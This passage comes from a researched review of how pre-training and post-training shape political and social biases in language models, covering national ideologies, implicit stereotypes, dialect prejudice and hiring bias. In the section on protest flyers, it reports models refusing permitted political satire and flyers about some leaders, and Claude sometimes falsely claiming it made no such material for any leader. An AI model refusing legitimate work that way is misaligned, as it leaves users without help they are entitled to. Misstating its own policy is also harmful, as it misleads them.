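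Most of these objections don't undermine Bladon and Bent's finding that something in Alibaba's post-training made Qwen far more likely to give a pro-China answer in this test. We don't know whether anyone at Alibaba wanted that. Bladon and Bent point out that training for helpfulness or harmlessness could shift a model's preferences between countries as a side effect.

### What pre-training has already put in place

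*It's the Humans, Not the Data* studied seven small models, which is too little evidence for the claim in its title, and other research finds political biases that come from the training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matches.

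They then continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on news scripted by the Chinese government, and gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on similar events had a weaker effect. The preference remained after post-training, and Meta had no part in creating it. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots.

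Domestic politics shows a similar pattern. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training data of three openly documented models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents at every stage of training. For OLMo 3, the ratio was 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training text and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used in post-training. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88), and most of the base models already showed this correlation.

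That is evidence against the bias coming from post-training alone, but it can't show how much each stage contributes. The stances in the different pre-training collections were very similar, and eight issues are a small sample for a correlation. Language models also did the political labelling, and they may have a political lean themselves. In checks against human labels, though, they missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, which would make the data look less left-leaning than it is.

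Stereotypes seem to form even earlier. Yahia and colleagues took more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training and tested them on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for the stereotyped sentence rose fastest during the first 7% of pre-training. Post-training hardly changed the overall score, although some types of stereotype shifted slightly. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to each sentence, whereas Bladon and Bent asked for a verdict. Post-training may therefore change a model's answers but leave many of its associations in place.

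### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared finished assistants from different companies. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published the study, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. The study covers 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, and 3,991 politically relevant people, nearly all from the past 150 years. The researchers asked each model about each person in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported.

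The researchers measured models' opinions indirectly, in two stages. First, a model received a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and wrote an ordinary description. Then, in a new conversation, the same model was shown that description as text by an unnamed author and rated the author's opinion of Snowden on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description of him as neutral.

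Asking a model to write a description is closer to everyday use than making it choose between A and B. But the same model also rated the tone of its text, so the score depends on both what it wrote and how it judges tone. A model that treats praise of a certain politician as plain fact might write a flattering description and rate it neutral.

The researchers labelled each person with some of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged the ratings for each tag. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Chinese models were more critical of people who oppose the Chinese government, and Russian models were relatively positive about people sympathetic to Russia and the Soviet Union. The researchers had subtracted the overall averages beforehand, so these scores show that one group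 of models rates dissidents lower than another does, but not what a neutral rating would be.

The contrast was clearest between Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English. The people the American models rated much higher were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much higher were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the language and the maker, so it can't show how much each contributes. In separate analyses, the researchers found differences by region as well as by language, which suggests that the makers' decisions matter. Those decisions include the choice of pre-training text, and the researchers say they did not try to identify causes.

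Models from the same country differed too. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. This matches the two companies' reputations, but the same analysis found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. In the election test of November 2026, however, OpenAI's and xAI's newer models recommended opposite parties in most races. Either the models have changed a great deal since 2024, or they lean differently when describing politicians than when recommending them.

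The two studies also disagree about Alibaba's Qwen models. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Buyl and colleagues found Qwen relatively favourable to the United States and Europe. Bladon and Bent found a smaller Qwen model of the same generation to be by far the most pro-China of the seven models they tested, even when prompted in Chinese. Differences in model size and method may explain the conflicting results, but it is hard to say from them what outlook, if any, Alibaba has given its models.

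### What developers themselves believe

Both studies use a company's home country as a stand-in for its developers' views, and neither asked any developers directly. Companies in different countries can also differ in the laws they follow, the customers they serve and the text available locally. A Chinese company has to follow Chinese regulations whatever its engineers believe. Buyl and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference between the Chinese models. They think Baidu built its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba may have wanted Qwen to do well in international rankings. If so, the models would reflect what the companies thought their customers wanted, which could be quite different from the "ideology of their creators".

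Some surveys cover both AI developers and the public, but their questions concern AI more than politics. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 researchers and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025. Of the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Only 32% of practitioners were strongly convinced that AI can't be creative, versus 74% of the public.

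The participants came from university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and most were European, so they do not represent the public or the staff of the leading companies. A larger survey by the Pew Research Center, which Loakman and Lin discuss, covered more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published AI research. It also found a gap, with the experts much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, the economy and education.

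If a model's answers about copyright or machine creativity matched practitioners' views rather than those of a large majority of the public, that would be better evidence of the makers' influence than a match on a subject where both groups agree. It still wouldn't show how the influence arose, because people who work in AI also write much of the text about AI.

The earlier finding that OpenAI's post-trained model most closely matched liberal Americans' survey answers is no evidence of what its raters thought, although some people attribute the match to them.

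### Deliberate steering

Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgement that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. Because xAI acknowledged the cause, nobody has to infer it from the company's country or reputation. But the change appears to have been to the software around the model, so the case shows that a company can redirect answers without retraining and provides little evidence about the effects of example answers or ratings.

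They also mention that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images. The suspension suggests that Google's own choices had produced results the company did not want.

American regulators are concerned about steering that companies keep secret. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the premise that companies do this speculative, and contrasts it with a problem he considers real, which was the subject of a report published that month.

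### Protest flyers and forbidden kings

The report Calvert discusses is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and that Meta funds through a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It sent the requests in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

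When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or government, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. That figure is uncertain because the sample had only ten places, and the plausible range is 2.8 to 27.

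Refusal rates differed widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. Claude wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times it was asked for each, but refused all five times for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In some refusals it falsely said that it didn't make such material about any political leader.

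American models were not more willing to attack Xi than Trump, which suggests they weren't simply taking their home country's side. Caution about danger is a more likely explanation than sympathy. When models said there was no good reason to join a protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Models that gave an opinion were also more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones.

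DeepSeek's models fit the home-country account better. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's usable responses about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. Only 2% of R1's responses about Turkey were favourable, so it didn't favour governments in general. The Board used American cloud services and switched off their optional safety filters, so these answers probably came from the models' training and not from a filter in DeepSeek's own app.

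The Board also compared the models' willingness to give opinions with their makers' stated aims. Anthropic says it works to "train Claude to be politically even-handed", and its models often declined to say yes or no about a government and offered facts or several perspectives instead. xAI aims to "maximize" users' control, according to its usage policy, and Grok almost never declined. Google has announced no comparable effort for Gemini, yet Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two models most reluctant to give an opinion. Most models refused to give opinions at similar rates for restrictive and permissive places, which the Board takes as a sign of a developer's general policy. Claude's flyers are harder to reconcile with even-handedness, because the model would help a protester against one head of state but refuse to help a protester against another.

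De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, doubts that any company could meet such an aim. He told PsyPost, in Dolan's article, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to emphasise some things over others. That may be true of a biography, but anyone can check whether a model refuses a request for one leader and grants the same request for another, whatever they think neutrality means.

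The Board says it cannot determine which training stage is responsible. It suggests that weak associations from the training text may explain some of the differences, and that the more consistent behaviour probably comes from post-training. The results for Taiwan support the first suggestion. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. No Taiwanese law explains the higher rate, but it could arise because the model learned to associate Taiwan with a dangerous dispute with China.

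Pre-training and post-training may also work together. Base models have no consistent habit of refusing requests, so the refusals probably come from post-training, when companies teach models to avoid helping with anything risky. The idea that mocking the Thai king is risky could come from pre-training, since a lot of text reports what happens to people who do it. In that case, no developer need have decided that Thailand's king deserves more protection than Britain's.

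## Stereotypes that remain behind approved answers

Pre-training and post-training can also teach a model two different expectations about the same group of people. In many societies, people hold prejudiced associations that a public norm forbids them to voice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, point out that Americans strongly support equal opportunities at work but still treat groups differently when they decide whom to hire, help or date. A model can match both expectations because it learns the associations from its pre-training text, and post-training then uses raters and written principles to reward answers that respect the norm.

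A model's explicit bias appears in its answers to direct questions about a group. Researchers infer implicit bias from tasks that don't ask for an opinion. Psychologists make the same distinction for people's attitudes, but for a model, "implicit" describes only the kind of test, not whether the model has an unconscious mind.

### Weddings for Julia, management for Ben

Bai and colleagues first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 three standard tests of explicit bias. One test describes two people, for example a Black and a White person who are both unemployed, and asks which didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the text didn't contain the answer, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also wrote about different social groups in a similar tone, and treated them almost the same in 70 yes/no decisions.

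The researchers then gave eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a word-association test. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

bias = share of A's words that fit A's stereotype + share of B's words that fit B's stereotype − 1

A score of 1 means every word went to the stereotypical label, and 0 means the assignments favored neither the stereotype nor its reverse. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1.

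The models were biased on 19 of 21 topics, including women and science, race and weapons, and old age. The bias usually matched the stereotype, although on sexual orientation the models favoured gay people. The racial bias was strongest for the word "black" and weaker for African names. "Black" also has gloomy meanings unrelated to people, as in "a black mood", so part of GPT-4's perfect score may reflect those meanings rather than racial bias.

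A second test checked whether such associations affect decisions. A model wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each a role. For example, GPT-4 described a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them would lead a workshop on weddings and which would lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The models' decisions were less biased than their word pairings, partly because the decisions varied more. The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word tasks. Some hiring tests, described in the next section, find that models favour women or minorities.

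When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, a one-point rise in its word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. That link may be partly artificial. GPT-4 made the decision right after writing its word pairings, and the decision used the same kinds of words, so it may have just continued the pattern.

The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. For example, it mostly agreed that female students should study science. An employer who has a model score applicants separately may therefore see less bias than one who has it choose between them. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* tested medical decisions that required comparing people and found that 66.4% of valid answers followed the discriminatory pattern. An unbiased model would average 50%.

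### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

The word test requires a model to match each word to a label, even if the word suits neither. Someone who rejects the idea that weddings are for women could still guess the intended answer. A high score may therefore show only that a model has learned the stereotype, which it needs to recognise prejudice in other people's writing. Bai and colleagues accept this, and say that a model with no such associations isn't necessarily desirable. The decision test is better evidence that the associations matter, but it also requires the model to give each person a different role.

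Models can sometimes recognize their own bias when prompted. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT made biased word pairings but pointed out the bias as soon as a follow-up prompt asked it to reconsider. In an earlier test by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 largely failed to spot the bias when asked to check its own answers, so the outcome may depend on the model version or the wording of the prompt.

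Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning this reasoning on reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied by model and subject. This result fits Bryson's distinction between absorbing biases from language and choosing which to accept, because reasoning gives a model something like that choice.

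### Counting the reasoning

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for bias in the length of models' reasoning. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, the timed word-sorting task described earlier, by counting reasoning tokens instead of measuring time. Reasoning tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes before its final answer.

Each prompt listed the names and words in the test, stated a rule and gave the model one item to sort. For example, a prompt might tell the model to treat men as related to career and women as related to family, then ask it to sort "Steve". Another prompt reversed the rule. In the paper's illustration, the model used 64 tokens under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, with 20 wordings of each request. The table covers the three tests on race and the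 three on gender, and shows how often each model used significantly more tokens for the reversed rule.

| Model | Tests with more tokens for the counter-stereotypical rule | Refusals across all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 6 of 6 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 6 | one answer |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5 of 6 | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 of 6 | 21.3% |

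Across the tests, o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the stereotype than when it followed it. In all six tests on race and gender, Claude instead used about 47 to 67 more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype.

Extra tokens can have causes other than prejudice, however. All five models, including Claude, also wrote more when they had to treat flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant. That rule is odd, and a model may use more tokens to check its reading of the instructions. The token count therefore partly measures how unusual a rule is compared with the training text. A higher count is still evidence of a learned association, but it doesn't show that the model would act on that association.

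A model may also write more because a rule seems objectionable. Lee and Lai think safety training probably explains Claude's reversal. Bias came up in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. Recognising the test can't simply explain the extra length, because Claude's reasoning on race and gender was longer under stereotypical rules, but it used the initials IAT, for Implicit Association Test, only 441 times under those rules and 1,231 times under counter-stereotypical ones. Lee and Lai leave the mechanism open.

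If strangeness and offensiveness both lengthen the reasoning, their effects can cancel out. For example, a model might write 40 extra tokens for one rule because it is unfamiliar and 40 extra for the opposite rule because it is offensive. The difference in reasoning length would be zero, even though the model has learned both the association and the norm against it. A small difference, like many of DeepSeek-R1's, is therefore poor evidence of weak associations.

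It is also uncertain how closely the length of a model's reasoning tracks its effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning text barely hurt a model's performance. OpenAI kept o3-mini's reasoning hidden, so nobody could check what the extra tokens were about. The models had no time pressure, unlike people taking the original test.

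Nearly all of the refusals came in the tests on race. Of Claude's refusals, 84% were of the stereotypical rule, which links African American names to unpleasant words, while 85% of o3-mini's were of the opposite rule, which links European American names to unpleasant words. A norm against prejudice should forbid both, so o3-mini seems to have learned a one-sided version in training. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

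### Stereotypes from 1933

A model may be more careful when names or words such as "black" show that a question is about race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) removed these cues in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by using only dialect to indicate race. The newest of the 12 model versions they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the clearest case of a model whose stereotypes differ from what the public says today.

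They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. For each adjective,

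association = average over all pairs of log(probability after the dialect version ÷ probability after the standard version)

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after a dialect tweet and 0.1% after its translation (invented figures), that pair would contribute log 2, or 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model links the adjective more strongly to the dialect. Tweets with unmatched meanings gave similar results.

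The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans chose the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. The first dates from 1933, and researchers repeated the exercise as recently as 2012. Over that time, participants' descriptions of African Americans became more favourable. The models' associations with the dialect agreed best with the 1933 answers, less with each later study, and hardly more than chance with those from 2012. The five adjectives that GPT-2 and two early models, Facebook's RoBERTa and Google's T5, linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also in the top five in 1933 and 1951.

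On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the models' top adjectives for the dialect were more negative than people's answers in any of the studies. When the prompt instead described someone as Black without using the dialect, most models chose adjectives more positive than people had in any year.

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

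### Why this is not a mirror of present opinion

The same models described African Americans with adjectives like those of 1933 when the prompt only hinted at race, and with adjectives at least as favourable as those of 2012 when it mentioned race. No single majority view can match both sets of answers. If the models simply reflected what Americans now think of African Americans, their adjectives should agree best with the most recent survey for both kinds of prompt.

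The claim that the models were more negative than any recorded human stereotype rests on an imperfect comparison. Participants in the Princeton studies described African Americans as a group, not the people who wrote these tweets. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a speaker giving an alibi was more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English, so people today might also judge the tweets' writers harshly. Participants in 2012 may also have hidden negative views, and researchers dispute how much of the improvement since 1933 is real. The study is strong evidence that the models' covert stereotypes differ from people's stated opinions, but weaker evidence that they differ from people's actual reactions.

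The models' stereotypes resemble those of 1933, but the models could have learned them from more recent text. Hofmann and colleagues point to "mock ebonics", online parodies of Black speech, as one way that such stereotypes enter training text. A writer who mocks the dialect today may well imply that its speakers are lazy and stupid, which would produce the same adjectives. The models would then have learned from people who write such parodies, and those people could be a small and unrepresentative part of the public.

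The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could fully explain the results.

### The same tweets, newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The researchers measured the gap between the two versions by dividing the average difference in ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

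When the models rated one tweet at a time, the standard English version scored higher on every trait. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 for "articulation" but below 0.2 for "determination". Schools teach that standard English is the articulate way to write, so a low score for articulation may follow a norm that many people openly support. A lower score for intelligence is harder to defend when both tweets mean the same thing.

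Showing the two versions together increased the gaps, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This agrees with Bai's finding that comparisons bring out more bias, although other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in these comparisons increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. They present this as contradicting Hofmann, but Hofmann's prompts named a race and contained no tweet, while theirs labelled a tweet as African American English. A model that has learned not to insult Black people may still rate a tweet labelled this way as less sophisticated. When the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias in Llama and DeepSeek-V3.

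*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found similar results in a broader test of 19 models, which answered 16 questions about texts in the two dialects. All 19 rated speakers of African American English as less hireable and angrier, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Most of the gaps were modest, and they were statistically significant in only 121 of the 304 combinations of model and question. In an extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick put the probability that the speaker had been in prison at 0% for standard English and 22% for African American English.

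### What post-training removes

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on the scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A person described as Black | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

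The first row improved a great deal, while the change in the second was too small to distinguish from chance. With only nine prompts per model, the test could have missed a modest improvement. The paper correctly reports that human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but the gap widened because the overt ones improved, not because the covert ones became worse.

The likely reason is that people who filter text or rate answers can easily recognise a racist statement about a named group, but may not notice that a model treats two dialects differently. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the dialects equally. Ratings can change only what differs between the preferred and rejected answers, so this bias would remain. Kalluri says in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers seem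 to have ignored this kind of racism or been unaware of it.

Even training aimed directly at the problem has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the same scores as its standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap on about half of the traits but widened it on others. The results were no more consistent when the model compared two tweets.

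Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, found a similar division in how models write about "us" and "them". They had each of 56 models complete 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", then used another program to classify the tone. In base models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human text from four large collections, the figures were 68% and 69%. Most individual models did not differ significantly from the human average, so the bias is roughly as large as one would expect from the training text.

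Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without instruction training. The trained models were significantly less hostile to "them" but not significantly less favourable to "us". This fits a norm that forbids insulting other groups but allows people to praise their own. The evidence comes from three pairs of older open model families. Many instruction-trained models also needed a different prompt from the base models, which may have affected some of the comparisons.

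Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on tweets by American partisans, which made it much more hostile to "them" and more favourable to "us". When they removed the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" before training, both biases stayed at about their original level or fell below it.

Post-training can also change a stereotype's tone without changing its content. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models wrote in African American English, their text contained stereotypes about the speakers' upbringing but had a more positive tone than text written by people.

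## Biases that contradict common stereotypes or exceed human ones

The dialect stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models would have been familiar to Americans in 1933. Other biases in models contradict common stereotypes or exaggerate human biases. The majority view predicts neither kind. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where older research on human employers gives some idea of what to expect.

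### Résumés that differ only in the name

Researchers test employers for discrimination by sending them job applications that are identical except for the name. An, Huang, Lin and Tai adapted this method to language models in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). They built about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and gave each a name that suggested a gender and a race. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

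The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. The last column assumes that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants.

| Applicants | Score compared with White men | Change in chance of going forward |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

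All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. The pattern held in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Comparing applicants only by race would have hidden nearly all of this pattern. If the groups are equally large, Black applicants average 0.07 points less than White applicants, because the bonus for Black women almost cancels the penalty for Black men.

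No human recruiters scored these résumés, so An and colleagues compare their results with earlier studies of employers. They say the models' pattern differs markedly from the usual human one.

### Choosing between two CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for each job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The jobs spanned 70 occupations, with ten job descriptions for each. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again in a fresh conversation, so a model that ignored the names would choose women half the time.

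In Rozado's hiring test, 22 models chose women in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and every model favoured women overall. The figure rose to 58.9% when each CV included a line stating the candidate's gender. The preference for women disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label equally often to men and women.

The preference for women also nearly disappeared when the models rated one CV at a time from 1 to 10. Women still scored slightly higher, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model's gap was statistically significant. The models therefore didn't consistently rate the women as better qualified. They seem to have used gender mainly to choose between almost equal candidates, and other irrelevant details had a similar effect. Candidates with pronouns after their name won 53% of the time against candidates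 without them. The candidate who came first in the prompt won 63.5% of the time, a larger advantage than women had.

Women won more often than men in all 70 occupations, although the difference for carpenters could be chance. Their advantage tended to be larger in jobs where a larger share of real workers are women (correlation 0.48). The models' stories about workers also had too many women overall, but ranked jobs by their share of women in the conventional order.

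Rozado did not establish the cause or compare the models with human recruiters. AI models also wrote the CVs. Because the CVs were deliberately similar in quality, the experiment can't show how much gender matters when one candidate is clearly better.

### How a company description changes the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a bias can appear or disappear depending on details of the prompt unrelated to the applicant. They gave models real IT résumés with the names changed and asked whether to invite each person to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

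With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the gap between the interview rates of Black and White applicants below two percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

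When models reasoned in writing before answering, the gap went away. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, in any model and with any of the three companies in the study, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps. They removed phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", but the gaps stayed about the same size. However, every prompt still contained an instruction against bias, so the models may have been compensating for the discrimination it warned about. If so, the instruction had this effect only in combination with other details, because it caused no such problem in the simple prompt.

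The models did not mention the bias in their explanations. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name's race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning. The researchers learned more by changing the open models' internal activity. For each model, they averaged this activity on texts about Black people and on texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race. They then moved the activity to the midpoint along that direction whenever the model read a résumé, and did the same for gender. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the decisions depended on race and gender rather than some incidental feature of the names.

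Here too, no people judged the same résumés. Bai and colleagues point out that Americans strongly support equal opportunities at work, so many members of the public would probably object to the result.

### Other groups and other tasks

Some tests show the opposite bias. In research announced by the University of Washington (2024), three models ranked more than 550 real résumés. They favoured names associated with White people 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time, and they never favoured a Black man's name over a White man's. Rozado describes research with similar results as testing models that compare embeddings of whole texts. Such models don't usually get the post-training used to make chat assistants, so they may stay closer to the associations in ordinary text.

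Models' biases also vary with the kind of decision. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones.

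Even within hiring, the size of the bias depends on the job. In *JobFair* (2024), seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical ones without names, and found that the effects varied by model, résumé type and group. One version of Gemini marked down only Black men, and only for a job in human resources. That result is tentative because it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper also reports some very large effect sizes, partly because a model's scores varied little within each group.

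*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested newer models on moral dilemmas. For dilemmas that didn't state the consequences, the table shows the percentage of decisions that favoured a group minus the percentage that went against it.

| Group | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +2.0 | −8.2 | −4.7 |
| Black | +1.4 | −2.4 | −6.7 |
| Hispanic | −4.1 | −15.8 | −3.3 |
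| Muslim | +7.3 | +3.5 | +4.8 |
| White | +2.2 | −3.1 | −3.5 |

All three models favoured Muslims, which contradicts a common Western prejudice, and all three were biased against Hispanic people. Several of the smaller figures are within the margin of error, but DeepSeek's bias against Hispanic people is not. Neither a preference for minorities nor a preference for the majority would explain both that bias and DeepSeek's other figures. The small model Gemma 2 9B showed no bias for or against any of the groups.

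### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues estimated in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

Nobody asked the model for these ratios. It saw pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. From many such choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. They then fitted a curve for each country:

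utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

Here b measures how much the model prefers one life in that country to the other outcomes, and a measures how much it cares about the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

exp[(b for Japan − b for the United States) ÷ a]

Suppose the two values of b differ by 1.15 (an invented figure). One Japanese life then equals about three American lives if a is 1, and about ten if a is 0.5. The preference between countries is the same in both cases, and the ratio grows only because the number of lives has less effect on the model's choices when a is smaller. The order of the countries is therefore more reliable evidence than the ten-to-one figure.

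The researchers didn't ask people to make the same choices, but no public seems likely to rank lives in this order, and Americans seem especially unlikely to.

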